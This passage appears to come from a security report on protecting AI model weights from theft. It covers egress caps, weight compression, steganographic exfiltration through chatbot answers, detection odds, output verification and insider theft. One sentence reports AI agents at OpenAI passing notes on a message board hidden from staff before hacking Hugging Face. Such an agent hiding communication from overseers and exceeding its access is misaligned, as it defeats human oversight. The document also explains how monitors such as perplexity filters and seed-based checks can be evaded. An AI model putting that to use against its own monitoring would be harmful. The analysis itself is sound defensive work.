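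A limit this low also blocks the developer's own large transfers. Enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection, and anything too big for the cap, including a new model, has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites. It mentions a speculative workaround in which couriers exchange training updates once a day. If developers followed the standard, the network would be nearly useless to a thief, but staff would regularly carry drives full of weights between buildings, and the model's secrecy would then depend on who could obtain the encryption keys.

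## How far can a thief shrink the weights?

If an egress cap would make stealing the weights take 40 days, a thief who first compresses them to a quarter of their size needs only 10. Compression matters much less to someone carrying a drive, who can already take 2 TB out of a building within a day.

### Why a thief can compress more than a developer

Developers compress their own models by quantisation, which means rounding the weights so that each takes up fewer bits. They usually stop at 4 to 8 bits per parameter, because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief doesn't need the model to run during the transfer and can unpack the file slowly afterwards. Further training can then repair some of the damage from compression, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

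In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared list of typical patterns. They compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, then trained them on public data to recover lost quality. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and compared their method with AQLM, an established method for models that have to run in compressed form.

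| Model and repair training | Bits per parameter | MMLU, Brown and colleagues' method | MMLU, AQLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion tokens | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, 50 million tokens | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

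The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter, while AQLM reduced it to guessing at the same size. The repair training used about 0.01 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Applying the same repair training to random weights gave a score of 25.6, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits it lost 22 points, nearly half of its lead over guessing. It may have needed more repair, since it is almost five times as large and got a twentieth of the training, but the experiment can't separate the effects of size and repair. At 3 bits the new method had no advantage over AQLM.

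MMLU also understates the damage to the small model. Brown and colleagues measured how well each model predicts ordinary web text, and at 1.15 bits the loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69. The compressed model therefore typically gave the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability the original gave it.

### The 16-fold and 160-fold claims

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits per parameter as 16-fold compression without a drop in performance. Compression from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold, and performance dropped slightly. The starting precision affects the ratio more than this rounding does. If a developer serves its model at 8 bits per parameter, the weights are already half the size, and compressing them to 1.15 bits is only a sevenfold reduction. From the 4.5 bits of Kimi K3's published file, the reduction is less than fourfold.

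Brown and colleagues also suggest that their method might compress Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. That would shrink a 140 GB file to less than 1 GB. But they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions, explaining that they lacked the resources for full evaluations. They measured only the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the original weights and the restored ones.

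A low average error doesn't show that a model works, because the weights themselves may be small or the errors may fall on the weights that matter most. Information theory gives another reason to doubt that 0.1 bits per weight is enough. If numbers are independent and normally distributed, no code that uses R bits per number can bring the mean squared error below 2^(−2R) times their variance. At 0.1 bits, this limit is 87 per cent of the variance, so most of the differences between weights would be lost. Real weights have some shared structure, which can lower the limit, but a near-perfect copy would need an extraordinary amount of it.

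The evidence is better for compression to just under 1 bit per parameter. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that the 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's first Llama series averaged 64.4 on seven standard benchmarks at 16 bits per parameter and 64.5 at 0.8 bits, a 20-fold compression with no measurable loss. However, the first Llama models had much less training than current ones, which probably makes them easier to compress.

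*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured the effect of training on more than 1,500 compressed models. It fitted this formula for the increase in a model's prediction loss:

increase in loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.53 ÷ (N^0.23 × P^5.5)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the bits per parameter. Ten times as many parameters cut the damage by a factor of 1.7, which fits Brown and colleagues' finding that larger models had smaller weight errors. But ten times as much training data multiplies the damage by 3.4. If a developer scales up both tenfold, the same compression therefore does twice as much damage. The study's explanation is that a model relies on fine differences between its weights only late in training, so rounding does little harm before then.

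The formula comes from models of up to 12 billion parameters and from ordinary rounding with no repair. Newer methods have done much better than it predicts. The formula predicts that 2-bit rounding would badly damage even a 405-billion-parameter model after less than 0.1 trillion tokens of training, and frontier models train on far more than that.

### Results on trillion-parameter models

The best evidence on large models comes from researchers who want to run them on less hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, takes up 595 GB as published, at about 4.5 bits per parameter. Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026), in *GSQ*, reduced nearly all of its weights to 2.13 bits, which roughly halves the file. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 89.3 to 76.6, while its coding score rose. Its successor, K2.6, lost only 4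 points on the same science questions and 2 on competition maths after compression. The researchers had guided K2.6's compression with a broader range of sample text, though the change of model may also explain part of the smaller loss on science questions.

*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) compares three ways of compressing K2.5 to between 2.1 and 2.8 bits per weight in its experts, the internal blocks that hold most of its parameters. All three kept 94 to 98 per cent of the original model's average score on six general benchmarks. Deleting half of the experts and leaving the rest at 4 bits gave the best average. Long reasoning suffered more. With the paper's own method, the model kept 96 per cent of its general score, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME maths competition fell from 95.7 to 84.7 per cent.

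Losses grow quickly below 2 bits. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProQuant*, compressed the experts of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its average score on six benchmarks fell from 80.9 to 78.5 at 2.5 bits and to 67.3 at 1.5 bits. When they cut the experts in the first layer to 1 bit, later layers couldn't correct the resulting errors. Deleting some experts entirely and keeping the others at 2 or 3 bits worked better.

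A thief can accept some of these losses, because they can run a less reliable model more than once on the same problem. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested a one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B on four sets of programming problems. On a single attempt, it solved 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points fewer than the 16-bit original. With two to four attempts, and tests to pick out a working program, it matched the original's single attempt on all four sets. This works only for tasks where the user can easily check the answer, which is often true of software exploits but usually not of scientific advice.

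The table applies different levels of compression to a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3 and gives the best evidence for each.

| Bits per parameter | Size of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model | Evidence that the model still works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 1.56 TB | Moonshot's published file |
| 2.13 | 0.75 TB | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with losses of up to 13 points |
| 1.15 | 0.40 TB | Qwen2-1.5B after repair, with a loss of 1.6 points on MMLU |
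| 0.5 | 0.18 TB | Slightly below the lowest level Brown and colleagues tested on MMLU |
| 0.1 | 0.035 TB | Weight error only |

A thief could therefore realistically halve the size of a 4-bit frontier model, and could plausibly shrink it fourfold with extensive repairs. Dadgarnia and colleagues mention that an earlier method, QMoE, compressed a trillion-parameter model to less than 1 bit per weight. But that model was Google's Switch Transformer, a research model from 2021, so the result is weak evidence of how far a thief could compress a heavily trained model of 2026.

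The thief also has to compress the weights on the developer's own machines before taking them out. Dadgarnia and colleagues' method needs temporary data two to five times as large as the weights it is working on, and it runs thousands of long text samples through the model. Simpler methods need less work inside the data centre but damage the model more, leaving the thief more to repair afterwards. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of theft times leave out the work of compressing the weights on the victim's servers, where the defender might notice it.

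### Compression without any loss

Lossless compression lets a thief shrink the weights and later restore every one exactly, as a zip file does with a document. It works on 16-bit weights because their format has room for numbers that never occur. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the exponent, the 8-bit part of each weight that sets its scale, contains only about 2.6 bits of information. The models used around 40 of its 256 possible values. Encoding the exponent in fewer bits shrinks the file to about 70 per cent of its original size.

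Weights stored in formats with fewer bits can often still be compressed somewhat. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reduced 8-bit floating-point weights to between 55 and 70 per cent of their size. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, calculated that perfect compression could shrink 16-bit weights by a factor of about 1.5. For widely used formats that give each small group of weights its own scaling factor, they calculated a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. If Kimi K3's format is similarly compressible, perfect compression would shrink its 1.56 TB to between 1.2 and 1.4 TB.

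Tan and colleagues also report possible reductions of up to tenfold, but these are for plain 4-bit formats without group scaling. Most weights in these formats round to the same few values, so rounding discards much of the information before lossless compression begins.

### From file size to days

Brown and colleagues convert the size of the weights into a theft time for one detailed scenario. A remote attacker has taken over a public chatbot's inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. The defender checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal answers. The thief therefore has to use steganography, which means hiding data inside ordinary-looking content, and collects it through accounts that receive the chatbot's answers. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a physical insider, who could copy the weights onto a USB drive. The time in days is

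T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

where:

- M is the size of the model in bits before compression. They assume 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 TB).
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. They assume 1/32, which is 0.5 bits per parameter.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to an average user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls. They assume up to 200,000.
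- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume up to 0.1.

The paper assumes that each user of a text-only service receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief could then send out 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 0.6 GB. Sending the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. At 1/32 of the size, it would take 188 days.

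If each user also receives one 1.5 MB picture a day, E rises to 12.24 million bits. The uncompressed model then takes 118 days and the compressed one less than four. The table also covers services that add half an hour of speech or video a day, and the compression levels other researchers have tested.

| Bits per parameter | Text | Text and pictures | With speech | With speech and video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
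| 16 | 6,000 days | 118 days | 5.9 days | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,500 days | 29 days | 1.5 days | 56 minutes |
| 2.13 | 799 days | 16 days | 19 hours | 30 minutes |
| 1.15 | 431 days | 8.5 days | 10 hours | 16 minutes |
| 0.5 | 188 days | 3.7 days | 4.4 hours | 7 minutes |

The best-known results, 188 days and less than four days, depend on the bottom row, which assumes 0.5 bits. Brown and colleagues tested no level below 0.58 bits on MMLU, and at that level Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points. At 2.13 bits, the level tested on trillion-parameter models, each theft takes about four times as long as at 0.5 bits, so the shorter one would take about 16 days, which is still a serious threat.

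Adding one picture per user per day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the 32-fold speedup from compression. The hidden share of 0.1 comes from research on text, in which researchers hid about 5 bits in a word that takes up 40. Brown and colleagues apply the same share to pictures, speech and video for simplicity. They expect these formats might hide more, but they didn't test it.

The number of accounts matters just as much. Brown and colleagues assume that the service has 100 million daily users and that the thief could control 0.2 per cent of the accounts, or 200,000, without causing obvious suspicion. With only 2,000 accounts, each theft in the table would take a hundred times as long, and even the compressed theft through text and pictures would take a year. The calculation also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much the thief sends.

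A cap on outgoing data does little against this thief. The text-only service sends its 100 million users 3 TB a day in total, and the thief uses only 0.6 GB of it, one part in 5,000, so a cap high enough to serve the customers won't stop the thief. The cap and the traffic checks are still useful, because without them the thief could send the weights out directly, without accounts or hidden messages.

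### Small models and adapters

Some thieves might settle for a smaller model. Developers also offer small, cheap models, often made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Galanti and colleagues' results suggest that a small model can still be valuable. They compared two Qwen coding models from the same family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Given eight attempts at each problem and tests to choose among those attempts, the smaller model essentially matched a single attempt by the larger one on one set of problems and beat it on three.

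A 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model is 5.6 GB, compared with 65.5 GB for the larger model at 16 bits. Even when the 4-bit model had to write its own tests, it came within 4 percentage points of the larger model on all four problem sets. Without further compression, sending 5.6 GB through Brown and colleagues' text-only channel would take about nine days. But extra attempts can't give a model abilities it lacks. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the four sets for these models, 500 attempts at each problem produced no correct answer for 57 per cent of the problems. A thief who wants a frontier model for its most advanced abilities would gain little from a small one.

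Adapters are even smaller, at 10 to 200 MB. A thief could send one through the same text-only channel in 24 minutes to 8 hours. Compressing ordinary answers and lowering the cap to match would help only a little. For a 100 MB adapter and a cap that starts at 1 GB a day, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that this would increase the delay from 2.4 hours to about a day. Only the ten-bit question scheme would increase it to 25 days.

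An adapter is useless without the model it modifies. If that model is closed, the thief has to steal it too. If it is open, anyone can download it and the adapter is the only secret, so file size gives the company very little protection against hackers or employees.

### Changing the weights to make theft harder

Brown and colleagues also tested defences that alter the weights themselves, including one that makes them harder to compress. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarities between the rows of each weight matrix, since compressors exploit such similarities. Compressing the weights with the same error then took 3 to 10 per cent more bits, though the measurements were noisy. At best, this would lengthen a 188-day theft to about 207 days.

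Brown and colleagues tested a second defence, a variant of Greenblatt's suggestion to reorder neurons regularly. They rotated the weights in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. They found that an attacker could convert differently rotated pieces to a common form and recover a usable layer with tens of steps of extra training. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, but an attacker could work on one at a time. Adding noise to the weights increased the attacker's reconstruction error by nearly 50 per cent but reduced the model's MMLU performance by 6 per cent. Brown and colleagues expect that a sophisticated attacker could filter out this simple kind of noise, so they don't consider the defence sufficient on its own.

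They had the most success with forensic watermarks, hidden marks that identify a stolen copy. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights, and together these changes encode when and where that copy was in use. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single data-centre chip. After the marked model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

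That test is mild compared with the repair of Qwen2-1.5B, which used 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many, and followed compression that changed every weight. Brown and colleagues also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Even a durable watermark doesn't prevent theft. The developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, which a government could keep in its own data centres. If the developer recovers a copy, though, the mark can show which server it came from and when, which helps an investigation whether the weights left over the network or on a portable drive.

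## Would a slow theft be noticed in time?

An egress cap can make a theft take days or weeks instead of finishing before anyone could react, but monitoring still has to detect it. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, monitoring forces the thief to choose between getting caught and going so slowly that the model may be outdated by the time the copy is complete.

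Monitoring also depends on the cap. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* notes that detecting a thief who can take the whole model in one operation achieves nothing, because the weights are gone before anyone can respond.

### The chance of escaping notice

Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the thief's prospects. If the developer has a probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for T days is

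(1 − p)^T

They assume that the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, and that the theft fails if the developer detects it before the last byte is out. Their 188-day theft through text would then succeed 83 per cent of the time. If the daily chance of detection were 5 per cent, it would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts. But a four-day theft, which they consider possible when the service also outputs images, would still succeed 81 per cent of the time at that higher daily chance.

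The table shows the thief's chance of success in these two thefts, with and without compressing the weights to 2.13 bits per parameter, the level researchers have tested on trillion-parameter models.

| Theft | Duration | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text and pictures, 0.5 bits | 4 days | 99.6% | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| Text and pictures, 2.13 bits | 16 days | 98% | 85% | 44% | 3% |
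| Text only, 0.5 bits | 188 days | 83% | 15% | 0.006% | almost 0 |
| Text only, 2.13 bits | 799 days | 45% | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the 188-day theft, a developer needs only a 1.2 per cent chance of detecting it each day, compared with 44 per cent for the four-day theft.

Nobody outside the developers knows what p is. Brown and colleagues call their value "highly situational" and chose a low one because they expect thieves to adjust their activity to avoid attention. They also keep p constant regardless of the thief's speed, which the thief can choose.

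Suppose instead that p rises in proportion to the amount of data the thief sends each day. Doubling the speed then doubles the daily risk but halves the number of days, so the overall chance of success hardly changes. If an alarm goes off only above a fixed volume, the thief does best to stay just below it. Staff might also notice a stolen password in use or an unfamiliar program on a server. That risk doesn't depend on volume and grows with every extra day, which gives the thief a reason to hurry. Compression helps the thief in all these cases because it leaves less data to send.

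### How long intruders go unnoticed

Investigations at other companies give a rough idea of p. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that runs on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

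If the daily chance of detection, p, is constant, a median detection time of 14 days implies a p of 4.8 per cent, and a median of 122 days implies 0.57 per cent. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1 per cent, which implies a median of nearly two years (693 days) and so favours the thief. At 0.57 per cent, the 188-day theft would succeed about a third of the time and the four-day theft 98 per cent of the time.

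These conversions are crude. Dwell times leave out intruders who haven't been found, so the true p at these companies is lower. But a frontier developer probably watches its weights more closely than an average company watches its network, and few of Mandiant's intruders had to move terabytes of data.

The same figures can be used to estimate how tight a cap would have to be. With a median detection time of 14 days, the developer has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the intruder within 47 days. To make the theft of 2 TB last that long, the cap would have to be about 43 GB a day. With a median of 122 days, the developer needs 405 days to have the same chance, and the cap would have to be about 4.9 GB a day, which is far too low for a popular chatbot.

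A long theft can also last longer than the victim keeps its logs. Companies commonly keep them for 90 days, and Kutscher warns that after a 400-day intrusion they have no record of how it began. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases. In the rest, it came from outside the company. A developer can't count on an outside warning, because a government that stole a model could run it in private.

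Unusual activity has gone unnoticed for months at a frontier developer too. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents left each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about for months before the agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" and had since expanded its monitoring. The agents didn't steal weights, and a message board produces far less traffic than copying a model, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice a theft of weights.

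### What stands out in network traffic

Anomaly detection means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. Brown and colleagues expect it to work well on inference servers, which do only one job. Requests come in and answers go out in a consistent format, so even simple inspection should reveal a server sending out a large file. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request.

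However, the load on these servers varies a lot, and a thief can hide in the variation. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, the service sends out 3 TB a day and the thief uses 0.6 GB of it. If customers made 1 per cent more requests than usual in a day, the extra answers would come to 30 GB. That is fifty times the thief's share, so counting bytes at the boundary would not reveal this theft.

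Elsewhere in a developer's systems, transfers of terabytes are routine. Much of this traffic comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour what worked. Usually one group of machines runs the attempts and another does the training, so the training machines must repeatedly send updated weights to the others. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends new weights to every machine running attempts, with two to three times as many chips for attempts as for training. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving a 1-trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for existing software.

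Those transfers stay on fast local links, but practice can also run in another data centre. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that copying a full trillion-parameter checkpoint between two of Amazon's cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. They calculate that sending only the changed values would make each training step 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This implies that a step with full copies takes four to five hours, so a developer working this way would send five or six full copies, or 10 to 12 TB, to the other site each day.

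Some large transfers contain gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, rather than the weights themselves. Several groups of training machines may work on the same model and exchange gradients. With four groups and a model of only 32 billion parameters, this moves hundreds of gigabytes per round, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Backups and checkpoint copies add to the traffic.

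At a site like this, the size of one more 2 TB transfer wouldn't look unusual. Monitoring has to check where the copy is going and who ordered it, which is harder when the thief is an employee who knows what normal transfers look like. Weights leaving a hacked inference server would stand out much more, because these servers receive weights and have little reason to send them anywhere.

Legitimate transfers may also provide less cover for theft as developers make them more efficient. Jiang and colleagues measured six open models and found that at most 1.2 per cent of the stored values changed in a training step, because most adjustments are too small to survive rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that sending only the changes, in compressed form, cuts the volume by a factor of 60 to 101. A 2 TB copy would become an update of 20 to 33 GB. Developers want smaller transfers for speed, but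 the change would also make full copies rarer and easier to notice. The updates are of little use to a thief who doesn't already have the version they apply to.

### Looking for strange text

When a thief hides data in answers that customers asked for, the developer has to examine the answers to detect the theft. The simplest filters flag odd patterns such as long strings of digits, but a thief can evade these filters by encoding the data as words.

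In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed a filter in which a small language model would scan everything that leaves the servers and flag or block text with unusually high perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of one in four, the text has a perplexity of 4. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of at least 100,000.

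A filter that flags high-perplexity text could work despite many false alarms. If the developer let 100 MB of flagged text through each day, a thief who sent the weights as such text would need 20,000 days to move 2 TB.

The filter can miss hidden data because that data doesn't have to look strange. At many points in an answer, several words would fit equally well, and a thief who controls the choice can encode data in it while the text stays natural. A commenter on Karvonen's post raised this objection and argued that compression is better. The commenter said that if text is predictable enough to pass the filter, the developer could compress it and lower the cap, which sets a hard limit on how much data can leave. Karvonen replied that the filter still reduces how much data fits into each answer, and that it works best when the thief controls only some of the machines.

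### Recomputing the answers

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, try to stop the thief from choosing the model's words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses a random number to choose one. These random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen.

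Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" a probability of 0.4, and the software chooses "large" when a random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.35, an uncompromised server writes "large". If a thief makes it write "big" instead to send a hidden bit, a second computer can find the mismatch.

The comparison can't require an exact match, because computers round their calculations differently depending on the chip and workload. If the random number is 0.6001, a tiny rounding difference could change which word an honest server picks. The thief can still use these near-ties, which came up at about 2 per cent of tokens in the experiments.

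The proposed system logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some answers at random and estimates, for each token, how likely an honest server would have been to produce it with that seed. The verification server can check a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer token by token.

The developer also needs to check only a small sample. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 at random gives the developer a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The thief Brown and colleagues describe controls 0.2 per cent of the accounts, so the developer would need to check about 2,300. One odd answer proves little, though. If 1 per cent of answers were altered, the developer would have to check about 12,460 to have a 99 per cent chance of collecting 100 altered ones.

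Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity and still pass the check. If a service sends out 1 TB of data a day, stealing a 1 TB model would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who fills every token with stolen data, at about 16 bits each. Verification would cut that to 0.08 bits per token, or about 0.1 bits per word. Brown and colleagues' thief hides only about 5 bits in each word, so verification would slow this thief roughly 45-fold, and the 188-day theft through text would take more than 20 years. But Rinberg and colleagues tested only text, and the four-day theft sends nearly all of its data through pictures, so checking the text alone would add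 about two hours.

The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper limit for the conditions of the test. It is cautious in assuming that the thief can use every token that would pass the check, which would be hard in practice. But a thief could search for prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary chats do, and the researchers leave open how much this would help. A busy commercial service may also be less predictable than a test machine. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5 per cent of the points in the answers had two possible continuations. On their own machine, running Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2 per cent had more than one.

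### False alarms and trust

Rinberg and colleagues give two false-positive rates for the main result. The rate is under 1 per cent ("< 10^-2") in the abstract but 0.01 per cent (10^-2 per cent) in the list of contributions. The charts show the rate in per cent, so the abstract probably omits a percentage sign and the intended figure is 0.01 per cent.

The difference matters because the rate is per token. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent means that about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers contain at least one wrongly flagged token. At a rate of 1 per cent, 99 per cent of them do. The rate covers only tokens classed as "dangerous", and up to another 0.5 per cent may fall into a milder "suspicious" class.

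In either case, a single flagged token doesn't prove theft, so a developer has to add up the scores for each user, machine or period. The best way to do this depends on how the thief spreads the data, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice to each developer's security team.

The protection also rests on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs the correct code, and the thief hasn't broken into it too.
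- The logs record exactly what left the data centre, and nobody can alter them.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The verification server doesn't become another way out for the weights. It needs its own copy of the model, but it has to send out only its verdicts, so its egress cap can be very low.
- The thief can't choose the seed. Otherwise the thief could try many seeds until one produced the right words, and the answer would pass the check. The researchers' description of the attacker contradicts this assumption, because it lets an outside accomplice set the seed.
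- There is no other route, such as the timing of messages, a developer's laptop or the theft of a drive.

An employee who runs the logging system could make at least one of these assumptions false, but a remote attacker who controls only the inference servers may not be able to.

### From detection to halt

Detecting a theft is useful only if the developer can stop it before the thief has enough of the model. The most precise published response time comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for stopping models on the company's research machines. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails. It covers every research job that runs a model, including practice during training, evaluations and data processing.

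OpenAI gives this figure for research jobs, not for the servers that answer ChatGPT users. Control Room stops models from producing output, but a thief can copy the weights from storage without running the model.

OpenAI has a separate automatic stop for its training environments, which have no internet connection. It ends the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A person who copies the model's weights wouldn't necessarily trigger this stop, because it responds to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's bandwidth controls are closer to what is needed, since they can block outgoing traffic that looks like a theft, but Anthropic's description gives no response time.

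Even a halt that stops all outgoing data within 35 seconds would need a cap on transfer speed to be reliable. In that time, an unrestricted 100 Gbit/s link carries about 440 GB, more than a fifth of a 2 TB model, while a link capped at 10 Mbit/s carries 44 MB. With such a cap, the data lost during the halt is negligible compared with what could leave during the days or months that detection may take.

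The 35 seconds also start only when someone has decided to act, and that decision may be slow. On a public service, a false alarm could cut off paying customers. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest a gradual response. The developer would first limit how much suspect accounts can receive, then isolate suspect machines and investigate. During a day of deliberation, Brown and colleagues' text-only thief could take 0.6 GB, about half a per cent of the compressed file, while the thief who also uses pictures could take more than a quarter of it.

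## Could someone with physical access carry the weights out?

An egress cap limits how much data leaves a data centre over the network, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. Neither do checks on network traffic or on the model's answers. A fast portable drive can copy 2 TB in about an hour or less, so the size of the weights is a minor problem for an insider on site. The main problems are reaching a machine or drive that holds the weights, getting the data in readable form and leaving the site with it.

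According to RAND (2024), the large size of frontier models makes copying or stealing them "easier to monitor or prevent". RAND contrasts the weights with a model's architecture, the plan of its calculations, which an engineer could memorise. Nobody could memorise trillions of weights, so a physical thief needs a storage device, which guards can look for. But a thief would also need a storage device to steal a 10 GB model, not just a 10 TB one.

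### Why a stolen drive may be useless

Data-centre operators commonly encrypt their drives, so a thief who pulls one out of a server can't read it without the key. The key is typically 32 bytes long, whether it unlocks a 2 TB file or a 20 TB one, so the size of the model adds no protection here. An egress cap wouldn't help either if an insider took the encrypted drive and a hacker took the key, because a 10 Mbit/s link that takes weeks to send the weights can send the key in 26 microseconds.

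Developers therefore try to keep the key away from the drives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer, recommends a key management system, a separate service that holds the keys and decides which machines may use them. The encrypted weights can then stay in ordinary cloud storage. The paper compares three places for this service:

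- **The cloud company's own key service.** This is the most convenient option, but the cloud company can reach the service both physically and over its network, and could bypass the developer's rules.
- **A machine that the developer owns, possibly at another site.** The cloud company then has no control over the keys, but the developer has to secure the connection and build a reliable key service itself, which is difficult.
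- **The protected part of the inference server.** The key never leaves the hardware that uses it. This is also hard to build, but according to the paper, RAND's requirements for its two highest security levels effectively demand it.

For especially dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Encrypting the drives doesn't protect the weights once the model is running. Computing on encrypted weights is still far too slow for large models, so a server has to decrypt them before using them. The decrypted copy is then in the AI chips' memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

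A larger model also spreads that readable copy over more hardware. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, the usual number in one server, have a little over 2 TB of memory in total. A 2 TB model barely fits, and a 10 TB model needs at least five such servers. Someone who read the memory of one chip would get about an eighth of the smaller model or a fortieth of the larger one. A stored copy of either model could fit on a single drive, since the largest data-centre drives hold more than 100 TB, but storage systems usually divide files among many drives.

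### Getting the storage past the door

A thief needs somewhere to connect a device to copy data from a running machine. Operators can disable or block a server's external ports and set an alarm that goes off when anyone connects new storage. Cameras and locked racks make it harder to work on a machine unnoticed. If technicians have to work in pairs, a thief must also deceive or recruit a colleague.

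A thief who removes a drive from a server doesn't need to copy anything, but monitoring software can report the missing drive immediately. Theft of failed or worn-out drives is harder to detect, because somebody is supposed to take them away. If an operator has 10,000 drives and 1 per cent fail each year, 100 drives leave service annually, and any of them may hold part of a model. Operators can shred these drives on site. They can also destroy a drive's encryption key, which makes everything on it unreadable at once, however much it holds.

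Searches at the exit are the last obstacle. They gain little from the size of the weights because storage devices are so small.

| Obstacle | Effect of a model growing from 2 TB to 10 TB |
| --- | --- |
| Encrypted drives, with keys held elsewhere | None: the key stays the same length |
| Weights split across machines | The thief has to read at least five servers instead of one or two |
| Disabled ports | None |
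| Cameras and paired work | Copying takes five times as long, so there is more time to notice it |
| Exit searches | Very little: two portable drives instead of one |
| Destruction of retired drives | The operator has more drives to track and destroy |

A strict cap has a much larger effect than any of these, because a remote attacker can need months longer to send the larger model. Encryption is probably the strongest obstacle in the table, but it would protect a small file equally well.

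### Confidential computing

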